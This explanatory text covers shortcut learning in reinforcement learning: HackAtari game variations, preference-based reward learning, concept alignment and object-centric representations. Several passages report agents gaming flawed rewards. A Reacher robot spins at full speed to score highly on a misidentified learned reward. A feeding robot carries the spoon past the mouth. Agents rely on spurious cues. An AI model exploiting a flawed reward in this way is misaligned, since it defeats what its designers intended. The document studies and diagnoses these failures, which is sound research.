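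### Atari games made easier

Pong and CoinRun might be unusual cases. Blüml and colleagues looked for shortcuts more widely with HackAtari, a set of more than 200 variations on 33 Atari games. They couldn't edit the games' proprietary code, so they overwrote values in the console's memory while the games were running. For LazyEnemy, they read the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, reset the opponent's vertical position to its previous value.

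They focus mainly on variations that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. An agent that does worse when a game gets harder may just lack the skill for the harder version, but that doesn't explain a drop in performance when people find the new version no harder than the old one.

The researchers tested six deep agents: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. All had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, but not on the variations. C51 was available for only some of the games. The appendix lists 32 variations by name across 17 games, although the text gives the number as 30 in one place.

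For the human comparison, the researchers chose 15 games with one variation each. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, were evaluated on it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. They received a bonus for high scores. According to the appendix, 160 people finished, and the researchers kept 128 after removing those who had stopped playing, skipped parts or had technical problems. A figure of 134 participants also appears at one point in the main text, but the difference is not explained, so 128 is the better figure. This is only eight or nine people per game.

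The table shows scores in the original game and in the variation, based on the interquartile mean of each player's games.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: player drawn as a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix: Obelix version | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars give chase | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
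| Bowling: different pins | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
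| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid: limited shooting | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner: no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

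People's average score rose in 13 of the 15 games. It fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man and slightly in Bank Heist, where the police cars are harder to escape but robberies are worth more. Many of these changes are uncertain because so few people played each game, and the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap in all but six games. It is safer to say that people mostly held or improved their scores.

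IMPALA was the most robust deep agent, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. It outscored these fairly inexperienced players in 12 games on the original versions, but in only five on the variations.

To calculate the losses, the researchers compare scores after subtracting what random play earns in the same version:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

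Here $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the random score. Random play at Pong earns −20.6 in both versions, so DQN's drop from 19 to −15 is a change of −86%, and people's rise from −15.2 to −12.2 is a change of +55%. Subtracting $R$ matters in Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose to 62. This counts as a loss because random play earns about 90 points with the new pins.

Percentages also exaggerate the contrast. People scored so low at Pong that three extra points were a 55% improvement, while an agent with 19 out of a possible 21 points had almost no room to improve. In the easier version, DQN and the human players were only about three points apart.

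The choice of games also makes the contrast larger. Blüml and colleagues picked variations on which most agents got worse and on which they expected people not to, so "10 out of 15" doesn't estimate how often a random change would hurt IMPALA. By the same formula, IMPALA lost more than half its score on six of the other 17 variations they tested. Its score can also rise when a change makes the game easier. In a version of Star Gunner with motionless flying enemies, it rose from about 167,000 to 878,000. Even so, each of the deep agents did significantly worse across the full set of variations than on the original games.

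The human gains are probably somewhat too large as well. People always played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice. At least some knew beforehand what had changed, because the sample instruction page for Freeway says that all the cars have stopped. The agents got no such notice. This can't explain why an agent's score would fall to zero, but a fairer test would have switched the order for half the players and told none of them what had changed.

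### Agents that start from objects

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive object positions or simplified pictures of the objects instead of the full screen. These agents hardly reacted to colour changes. Recolouring River Raid cut the pixel-based PPO agent's score from 16,186 to 368, while two agents that see masks marking the objects stayed close to their original scores of about 7,950. Against the lazy opponent in Pong, the same two agents' scores fell by about six or seven points, while the pixel-based agent's score fell by 33.

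The agents with readable decision trees, from Delfosse and colleagues' work, had the smallest losses, about 20% overall and less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to the gameplay still caused large losses for the object-based agents. In Kangaroo without enemies, none of these agents scored a point. A list of objects removes shortcuts based on colour, but an agent can still learn the wrong relationship between the objects, as the decision tree did when it compared the two paddles. The comparison with pixel-based agents is imperfect because the two agents that take masks as input had trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million.

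### How much these failures prove

One could argue that pixel-based agents aren't at fault for failing to generalise, because their training didn't require them to. An agent that trains on one fixed version of Pong and scores 19 has done what its training rewarded. The opponent's paddle is a good guide to the ball in that game, so using it isn't an error. People have seen many games and know that a change of colour rarely matters.

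An agent's features may differ from the ones people have in mind because its training never gave it a reason to prefer ours. This difference doesn't show that deep agents are unable to learn better features. Blüml and colleagues come close to claiming that they are when they conclude, in answer to "Reward is enough" by Silver and his co-authors, that reward alone won't produce agents that truly understand. But "Reward is enough" is about rich environments, and a single unchanging Atari game is not one.

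If that is the problem, more varied training might solve it. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin when as few as 2% of training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins only in the rightmost fifth. This is encouraging because it means training levels don't have to cover every case the agent will meet.

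The remedy worked less easily in a maze with a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner kept going there when it was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a larger region around that corner. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

The kind of variety matters more than the amount. The CoinRun agents had trained on a huge number of levels with different obstacles, but the coin was always in the same place. People have to suspect a shortcut before they can vary the right thing. Researchers had been training agents on Pong for more than a decade, but as far as Delfosse and colleagues know, nobody had noticed the agents' shortcut in that game before their decision tree revealed it.

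Showing that an agent fails is also easier than saying what it has learned. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother trying to reach her joey at the top of the screen, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys at the bottom earns more points. An agent that earns all its points by punching monkeys will score nothing when there are none. It may still have good concepts of monkeys and joeys, and the fault would then lie in the scoring, as it did for the agents that did not serve in Tennis.

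Another reason colour changes are ambiguous is that DQN and PPO receive the game in greyscale. Turning a boxer red changes its shade of grey, and the new shade may stand out less from the background. A change that is trivial for people could therefore make the boxer harder for the agent to detect.

The Freeway results show that one failure is not enough to identify the feature an agent has learned. PPO's score fell from 31 to 8 when all the cars stopped, but rose above the original to 39 in another version, where the cars stop at the edge. IMPALA did the opposite, scoring 35 in the first version and 11 in the second. Neither agent's pair of results can be explained by saying that it times its crossings by moving cars, though PPO's first result alone might suggest this, or by saying that it understands the road. To identify the feature, researchers would need a test on which the possible explanations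 predict different behaviour, like the permeable wall in CoinRun.

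## What happens when human preferences are learned from images

In the CoinRun and Pong experiments, the designers gave their agents the right reward. For tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write a reward function, so researchers fit one to people's judgements. The fitted function can also rely on a shortcut.

### From choices between clips to a reward

Researchers had learned rewards from human comparisons before, but for much simpler tasks. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made the method work for deep reinforcement learning. Their system trains two networks, a policy and a reward function $\hat r$ that takes the place of the game's score:

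1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy with $\hat r$ as the reward.
2. A program takes pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
3. The person chooses the better clip, calls the two equally good, or says that no comparison is possible, in which case the program discards the pair.
4. Supervised learning adjusts $\hat r$ to fit all the answers so far.

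These steps run side by side throughout training, so people keep judging the agent's newest behaviour.

Fitting the reward requires a formula that connects rewards to choices. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. We add up the predicted rewards in each clip and compare the totals:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^i, a_t^i)$$

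Here $o_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the observation and the action at step $t$ of clip $i$. If the totals for clips 1 and 2 are 3 and 1, the formula predicts that the person will choose clip 1 with probability $e^3/(e^3+e)$, or about 0.88. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the actual choice. This pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the person chose clip 1 and 2.13 if the person chose clip 2, so training changes $\hat r$ most where the formula gave the actual choice a low probability.

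The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 103 and 101 give the same prediction as 3 and 1. Because the answers can't determine the overall level of the reward, the researchers normalized it to have a mean of zero. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. They trained several reward networks on different samples of the answers, averaged them, and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

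The method needs few human comparisons, and people took three to five seconds to make each one. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a comparable agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Each human-feedback result comes from a single training run.

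A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so if ties are rare, 5,500 answers contain less than 700 bytes, even less information than an agent gets from the score in two hours of Pong. In the Atari games, the reward network uses these answers to learn which parts of four consecutive frames matter to the person. Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons to train an Enduro agent to drive alongside other cars. It mostly succeeded but had trouble when the background changed.

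### Two rewards that fit every answer

To work through the earlier paddle example, suppose we describe each Breakout clip by two numbers: how many times the paddle returned the ball ($x_1$) and how many times it moved into the right half of the screen ($x_2$). The person cares only about returns. The learned reward for a clip is

$$R = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

By coincidence, every clip the person sees has as many returns as moves to the right. Suppose one clip in a pair has two of each and the other has none. Weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give totals of 2 and 0, so the formula gives the first clip a probability of 0.88 in both cases. The two reward functions make the same prediction for every pair, so they have the same loss however many clips the person compares.

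In a new pair of clips, the two features no longer occur together. In the first clip, the paddle returns the ball twice without entering the right half. In the second, it neither returns the ball nor enters the right half. Weights (1, 0) still give a probability of 0.88 that the first clip is preferred, but weights (0, 1) give both clips a total of 0, and so a probability of 0.50, even though one shows good play and the other shows none.

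Training can also settle on a mixture, as it can with the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. Weights (0.5, 0.5) fit the answers too, and they give the new pair a probability of 0.73. The problem arises when an agent starts to maximise this reward. Moving into the right half gives exactly as much reward as returning the ball and is much easier, so the agent can get more reward by moving back and forth across the middle than by playing.

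An ordinary classifier with the same flaw would make mistakes only when it happened to be given unusual clips. Reinforcement learning pushes the agent toward whatever the reward function overvalues, so the agent will tend to find situations in which the features no longer occur together.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this failure systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In their three main tasks, a simulated robot moves its arm to a target (Reacher), feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch on a person's arm. They replaced some of a well-trained robot's actions with random ones to get behaviour of varying quality. A program, rather than people, then compared 324 recordings by their true reward, producing 52,326 comparisons. The reward networks received numbers such as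 positions and joint angles instead of images.

The table compares the learned reward's accuracy on new pairs of recordings with the success of robots trained on either the learned reward or the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

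The Reacher robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the recordings, faster movement was weakly correlated with higher reward, so the learned reward increased slightly with speed. None of the recordings showed spinning at close to full speed, and at that speed the small error became very large. The learned reward gave the spinning robot 45.0 points, but its true score was −42.7. A robot trained on the true reward received only 3.4 points from the learned reward, but its true score was −5.6. The reinforcement learning had worked, since the robot found behaviour that the learned reward scored very highly.

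In the feeding task, nearly all recordings showed the spoon approaching from the front, where moving forward always brings it closer to the mouth. The learned reward increased with forward movement instead of closeness, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

Accuracy on new pairs couldn't reveal either error, because the new pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs. Accuracy was also a poor guide to which reward function was better. In one comparison, a model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% accuracy that was trained on less data.

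More comparisons helped in some tasks. Success at feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. Success at Reacher rose only from 4.0% to 10.0%, and success at itch scratching never got above 1.3%.

Tien and colleagues also removed distractors, which are inputs unrelated to the true reward. Eight of Reacher's 13 inputs are distractors, such as joint angles and speeds. The robot did far better without them, and its performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the robot had misused an input that does matter, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

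For itch scratching, the researchers tried more data, larger networks and removing distractors, but none of these worked. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. The network could have computed this from the positions and forces it already received, but it had not learned to. In another experiment, hiding the food from the reward network reduced success at feeding from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food. The reward network needs to see the food because it has to learn from choices that depend on spilled food.

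A simulated running robot is a partial exception. With the two larger sets of comparisons, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input. So preference learning can work well when the network is given the feature that matters.

In these experiments, the program made all the comparisons before the robot started to learn, which put the method at one disadvantage. In Christiano and colleagues' system, people would soon have seen clips of a spinning arm and voted against them. In their own tests, a Pong agent trained only on comparisons from the beginning of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Continued feedback is probably the best simple protection, but it takes more human time, and people can correct only what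 they notice in a short clip.

Asking better questions may also help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with deliberate coincidences. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stands still. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, but a reward function based on calm water would reward the agent for stopping anywhere.

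Their method selects the recordings whose rank would be most informative about the reward network, and sorts them from best to worst. Each newly ranked recording yields a comparison with every earlier one, without further questions. In a version of the task with lava, the method's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. Ordinary preference learning sometimes found the right goal and sometimes the wrong one, so its standard deviation over five training runs was 12.8, compared with 2.0 for their method. In a task where the agent had to find a particular door, all the methods did badly.

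Chen and colleagues themselves say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. Also, no method of this kind can separate two features that coincide in every recording, whatever questions are asked about those recordings.

### How far apart two descriptions are

These failures suggest that the robot describes situations in terms that differ from the person's. In a review of the robotics literature, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, propose a way to say how large the difference is. The robot turns its observations $o_R$ into features $\phi_R(o_R)$, and the person turns theirs, $o_H$, into $\phi_H(o_H)$. The representation alignment of the two is

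$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \lVert F^\top \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The sum runs over all sequences of states $s$ that the two might observe. The matrix $F$ approximates the person's features as weighted sums of the robot's. The first term is zero if the approximation is exact for every sequence, and negative otherwise. The last term subtracts a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for each feature the robot uses, because unnecessary features make spurious correlations more likely.

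Suppose the feeding robot's only feature is the spoon's position $d$ along a line through the mouth, with negative values in front of the mouth and positive values behind it. The person thinks in terms of distance, $|d|$. If the recordings only show the spoon at −2, −1 and 0, the feature is perfectly aligned, because multiplying $d$ by −1 gives the distance exactly and the error is zero. Once we include the positions 1 and 2, no multiple of $d$ equals the distance at every position. The best choice for $F$ is then 0, which makes the feature useless and leaves an error of 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10.

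The robot's feature contains all the information needed to calculate the distance, but the measure allows only weighted sums because learning a more complicated conversion could take a lot of human feedback. By this standard, raw pixels are badly aligned with human concepts even when they contain all the relevant information. There are many of them, and no weighted sum of their brightness values will indicate whether a robot is holding a cup by its handle.

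We can't calculate this measure for a real person because we can't observe their $\phi_H$. Bobu and colleagues found only a few studies that measured something similar. In one, features trained partly on human demonstrations were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In another, the robot was taught its features one at a time, and the resulting rewards had about a third of the error of rewards learned from raw observations. This advantage disappeared when the taught features were noisy.

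### Alice and the bakery

People's concepts also affect what we can infer from their behaviour. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyses inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers someone's rewards from what they do instead of asking them to compare clips.

In one example, Alice wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She doesn't know that some of the buildings are unlocked and that she could walk through them, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows about the unlocked buildings, and assumes that Alice does too, concludes that she prefers fast food.

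Formally, the observer sees a path $\zeta$ and looks for the reward function $R$ that best explains it. The usual method assumes that Alice plans with the true rules of the environment, $T$. Rane and colleagues let her plan with a simplified version $\tilde T$, in which every building is an obstacle, and infer both at once:

$$P(R,\tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

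To illustrate the inference, suppose we watch Alice on three maps. On one map, she can reach the bakery by the street, and she goes there. On the other two, the bakery is enclosed, and she gets fast food. Suppose also that people who think they can reach both places choose their preferred one 90% of the time.

If we assume Alice knows about the unlocked buildings, her three choices have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers fast food. Starting from even odds, we would be 90% confident that she prefers fast food.

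If she doesn't know about them, fast food is her only option on the two enclosed maps, and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If we weight her knowing and not knowing equally, we get (0.009 + 0.9)/2 = 0.4545 for the bakery and (0.081 + 0.1)/2 = 0.0905 for fast food. The probability that she prefers the bakery is now about 83%.

Rane and colleagues ran the same kind of inference on grid maps, using four scenarios in which the simulated walker did or didn't know about the passages and preferred one goal or the other. In the scenario like Alice's, the usual method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. The two methods did equally well in the two scenarios where the walker knew about the passages.

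They also showed the paths to 100 people. In Alice's scenario, 70% correctly inferred her preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. The participants' judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of the joint method and at 0.76 with those of the usual one, but each correlation rests on just four data points. Participants were also told in the instructions that walkers might overlook the passages, and were asked whether the walkers had, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have considered this possibility unprompted.

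The researchers also give a bound on how much performance an observer can lose by ignoring the person's view of the environment:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

The final factor measures the largest disagreement about what an action will do. It reaches its maximum of 2 when a door is certainly open in $T$ and certainly locked in $\tilde T$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is then 180. But discounted returns always lie between −10 and 10, so the returns of two policies can't differ by more than 20. The bound is therefore uninformative for a disagreement like Alice's, though it is useful when the disagreement is small.

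The word "prerequisite" in the paper's title is too strong for these results, because the usual method inferred the right preference whenever the walker's ignorance made no difference to the conclusion. The example does show that ignoring someone's concepts can produce a confident error that observing more choices of the same kind won't correct.

The observer also only needs to know what Alice's concepts are, not share them. A robot that adopted her view of the city would walk around buildings it could have walked through. Bobu and colleagues instead measure whether the robot's features are rich enough to reproduce the person's.

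Modelling a person's concepts also doesn't make their values easy to infer. If we had seen Alice only on the two enclosed maps, her choices would be what we'd expect from someone who likes fast food, and the same calculation would give the bakery a probability of only 36%. We needed the map with the open street to infer what she values, much as we need clips in which features vary separately to learn a reward.

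### Teaching features before the reward

If the wrong features are the problem, the person can put some of their effort into teaching the robot the features directly. Bobu and colleagues recommend first asking for input specifically about the representation, and then learning the reward. The features are simpler than the task, and the robot can reuse them for other tasks.

One such input is a feature trace. To teach a robot about closeness to a laptop, for example, a person might guide its arm from right above the laptop to far away, so that the feature gets steadily weaker. Every pair of points on the path provides a comparison, so a single trace with 100 points gives 4,950 comparisons. But the person has to know which feature is missing and be able to demonstrate it.

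Similarity judgements require less of the person, who looks at three behaviours and says which two are most alike, without having to name a feature. Training then moves the features of those two closer together. In an earlier study that Bobu and colleagues summarise, features trained with human supervision were usually better aligned than raw observations or features learned without people, but they did poorly when the person gave too few answers. The review emphasises that better-structured representations generally require more human effort.

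Most of this work used positions and other low-dimensional inputs. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to video with a method called representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL). They start with an image network already trained on photographs and retrain only its last layer, using rankings of three videos from best to worst.

Call the videos A, B and C in that order. The features should place B closer to A than C is, and the researchers again use the Bradley-Terry formula, with distances instead of rewards:

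$$P = \frac{e^{-d(A,B)}}{e^{-d(A,B)}+e^{-d(A,C)}}$$

If the distances are 1 and 3, this gives 0.88. The distance $d$ is the least effort needed to turn the features of one video's frames into those of the other, like the earth mover's distance between heaps of sand. Once the features are trained, the reward for the robot's behaviour is minus its distance from the most similar of ten expert demonstrations.

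The main test used a simulated robot arm that had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL led to a success rate of about 70%, as high as with the true reward. Ordinary preference learning from the same rankings reached about 10% at most. It improved with 300 rankings but stayed far behind. RAPL needed surprisingly few:

| Rankings used by RAPL | Success rate |
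|---|---|
| 150 | about 70% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 25 | about 45% |

In a harder version with extra objects in irrelevant colours, RAPL reached about 65%, while the alternatives again reached at most about 10%. The learned reward also worked for a make of robot arm that did not appear in the ranked videos. In a simpler two-dimensional environment, however, ordinary preference learning was competitive with RAPL.

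All of these rankings came from a program that knew the true reward. The policies also received the true positions of the objects, so only the reward depended on images. The results therefore don't show that a robot could also learn to act from images this way.

The comparison favours RAPL somewhat, because its reward uses ten expert demonstrations and ordinary preference learning got none. But demonstrations alone can't explain the result. RAPL's features made the difference, since Tian and colleagues tried the same demonstration-based reward with several other image networks, including some trained on large video collections, and none got above roughly 10%.

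Part of RAPL's advantage may come from how its reward behaves in unfamiliar situations. The highest possible reward is zero, which a robot gets by matching a demonstration exactly, so it can't keep gaining points by spinning ever faster. But RAPL doesn't remove the ambiguity in the Breakout example. If returning the ball and moving to the right coincide in every ranked video and every demonstration, the features can still represent the wrong one, because the rankings record which videos the person prefers but not why. In the test with irrelevant colours, colour did not determine which behaviour was better, so the rankings contained evidence against using it.

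In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), Tian, Wu and colleagues tested RAPL on a real robot with real human rankings. They first trained the robot to imitate 100 demonstrations per task, which included both good and bad habits. A person then ranked videos of its behaviour 20 times for each task. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings and used it to produce 200 artificial rankings, which the researchers used to retrain the robot. This time the robot itself worked from camera images.

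The user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by the handle, hold a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl, and lift a bag of crisps by its edge. The table shows the researchers' rounded figures for how often the user approved of the robot's behaviour in 15 trials of each task.

| Task | Before retraining | Ordinary preference learning, 20 rankings | Ordinary preference learning, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings made by hand |
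|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 20% | 30% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Fork | 20% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Crisps | 40% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 60% |

Averaged over the three tasks, ordinary preference learning achieved nothing with 20 rankings, while RAPL with 20 did as well as 100 rankings made by hand. A single trial changes a score by nearly seven percentage points, so RAPL's small lead over ordinary preference learning with 60 rankings on the cup and the fork could easily be chance. Its lead when both methods use the same number of rankings is much less likely to be chance. Needing fewer rankings matters in practice because collecting 200 for one task took the researchers about a day.

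## Describing the screen as objects and relations

Raw pixels are badly aligned with human concepts by Bobu and colleagues' measure. An object-centric representation replaces the pixels with a list of objects and their properties. For example, a frame of Pong could become a ball at position (80, 112), a left paddle at height 95 and a right paddle at height 140. The agent no longer has to discover that there is a ball, and it can calculate the ball's velocity by subtracting its positions in two frames.

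The list also lets the agent attach what it learns to types of object instead of whole screens. Suppose a game has a player, a key and a door, each in its own cell of a 10-by-10 grid. There are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 possible screens, and the key is directly to the right of the player in 90 × 98 = 8,820 of them. An agent that treats every screen as a separate state has to learn separately for each of those 8,820 screens that a step to the right picks up the key. A rule about players and keys covers all of them, and the agent can learn it from very few examples. Adding a rock in any of the 97 free cells increases the number of screens with the key directly to the player's right to 855,540, but the rule stays the same.

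A convolutional network does better than that agent because its filters can recognise a key anywhere on the screen. But in the networks Sokar and Castro studied, the next layer still had to learn separately what a pattern means at each position.

### Rules about types of object

Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a formal model, the object-oriented Markov decision process. It has four ingredients:

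- Classes, such as Taxi and Wall, each have a list of attributes.
- Objects each belong to one class and have a value for each of its attributes.
- Relations are true or false of a pair of objects. For example, touchN(taxi, wall) is true if the wall is one cell north of the taxi.
- Effects are changes to an attribute, such as adding 1 to the taxi's $y$ coordinate.

The state of the environment consists of the attribute values of all its objects. Rules connect conditions to effects and apply to whole classes of objects.

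The researchers' main example was Taxi, a small game in which a taxi picks up a passenger and delivers them to another place. The 5-by-5 version has 500 states and 26 wall objects. If there is a wall directly to the north of the taxi, the action "North" does nothing. Otherwise, it adds 1 to the taxi's $y$-coordinate. The agent has to learn this rule only once for all 26 walls.

Their learning algorithm, DOORMAX, describes each situation with seven yes-or-no digits. Four record whether there is a wall to the north, south, east or west. The other three record whether the taxi is on the passenger's cell, whether it is on the destination, and whether the passenger is inside. Suppose the taxi moves east from situation 1001001 and then again from 1000001. Both moves add 1 to $x$, and the two situations differ only in the digit for a wall to the west, so the agent treats this digit as irrelevant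 and stores the condition as 100\*001. It also discards the hypothesis that moving east sets $x$ to 3, because that fits only the first move.

For each combination of an action and an attribute, the agent can observe a change it was unable to predict at most

$$h(nk+k+1)+(h-1)$$

times. Here $n$ is the number of yes-or-no digits, $h$ the number of types of effect, and $k$ the largest number of different effects of one type. With $n = 7$, $h = 2$ and $k = 1$, that is 19 times, however large the grid is. The bound leaves out failed actions, such as driving into a wall, and in unlucky cases an agent could go through a great many of those first.

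In the 5-by-5 game, DOORMAX needed 529 steps to learn the best policy, while a comparable algorithm that learned the effects of moves position by position needed 1,676. In a 10-by-10 version with 7,200 states, over 14 times as many, DOORMAX needed 821 steps and the other algorithm needed 19,866. Both took about 0.3 seconds to compute each step on the larger grid, so DOORMAX's advantage there was that it needed less experience.

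Diuk and colleagues also tested their agent on the first screen of Pitfall, an Atari game in which a man jumps over holes and logs. A simple program found the objects by their colours. After 4,810 frames, or about 80 seconds of play, the agent had learned enough to cross the screen in the fewest possible actions. But people had supplied the classes, the relations and seven ready-made moves such as "jump right", and nothing in the game happens by chance.

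Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the earlier framework could learn only some classes of task efficiently. In both Taxi and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, an agent using their extended version could apply the rules it learned in one task to other tasks of the same game without retraining.

### Extracting symbols from images

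In their 2016 proposal, Garnelo and colleagues wanted a network to learn the objects from images. They based the design on four principles:

- Conceptual abstraction: the agent should be able to recognise that two situations are alike at a high level, such as the paddles in Pong and Breakout.
- Compositional structure: it should describe situations with elements that it can recombine without limit.
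- Common-sense priors: it should start with some expectations, for instance that objects persist and usually move along continuous paths.
- Causal reasoning: it should learn rules about what causes what, and use them to plan.

Their prototype put these principles into practice in a very limited form and did hardly any high-level reasoning. It extracted symbols as follows:

1. A small convolutional network learned to reconstruct 5,000 randomly generated images of the game's objects.
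2. At each position in a new image, the program kept the strongest filter response and discarded weak ones. Ideally, each position that remained stood for one object.
3. It compared the filter responses at these positions and gave objects with similar responses the same type. An object that matched no known type started a new one.
4. It matched objects between frames by their distance, by how often one type had turned into another, and by their number of neighbours. The distance score was $1/(1+d)$, so a candidate one cell away scored 0.5 and one three cells away 0.25.
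5. It recorded how the relative positions of nearby objects changed.

The agent then kept a separate table of Q-values for each pair of types. To choose an action, it added up the values from the tables that applied to the objects around it. Whatever it learned about one circle therefore applied to every circle.

In the test game, the agent moved a plus sign around, gaining a point for each cross it touched and losing one for each circle. About half of the objects an untrained agent touched were crosses. In random layouts, the symbolic agent raised this share to about 70% within 200 rounds of 100 steps, while DQN was still near 50% after 1,000 rounds. The symbolic agent also reached about 70% in random layouts after training only on a fixed grid. But DQN did better on the fixed grid, where it learned a diagonal route that touched only crosses, while the symbolic agent stayed at 70%.

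DQN might still learn the random layouts with more training, since it received only 100,000 steps, 1/500 of the number it had for each Atari game. The images were also an easy test of finding objects, because they showed just three shapes on a plain background.

### Where the list comes from

OCAtari, a 2023 tool by Delfosse and colleagues, reads the objects in an Atari game from the console's memory. Bellemare and colleagues' linear learner gained nothing from the same memory, but it received the raw contents, while OCAtari translates them into objects with positions. Someone has to work out which of the memory's 128 bytes mean what in each game, and the method doesn't work for a robot or for a game whose memory can't be read.

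The alternative is to find objects in the image. The table compares the main methods, based largely on the review in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | What people provide | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Console memory | The meaning of the memory, game by game | Needs access to the inside of the game |
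| Trained detector, such as YOLO | Many labelled images | Recognises only the types it was trained on |
| Detector that takes text, such as GroundingDINO | A description in words | Struggles with unusual things, such as video-game characters |
| Video segmentation, such as Cutie or SAM2 | Outlines of the objects in a few frames | Loses objects in unfamiliar poses and confuses identical ones |
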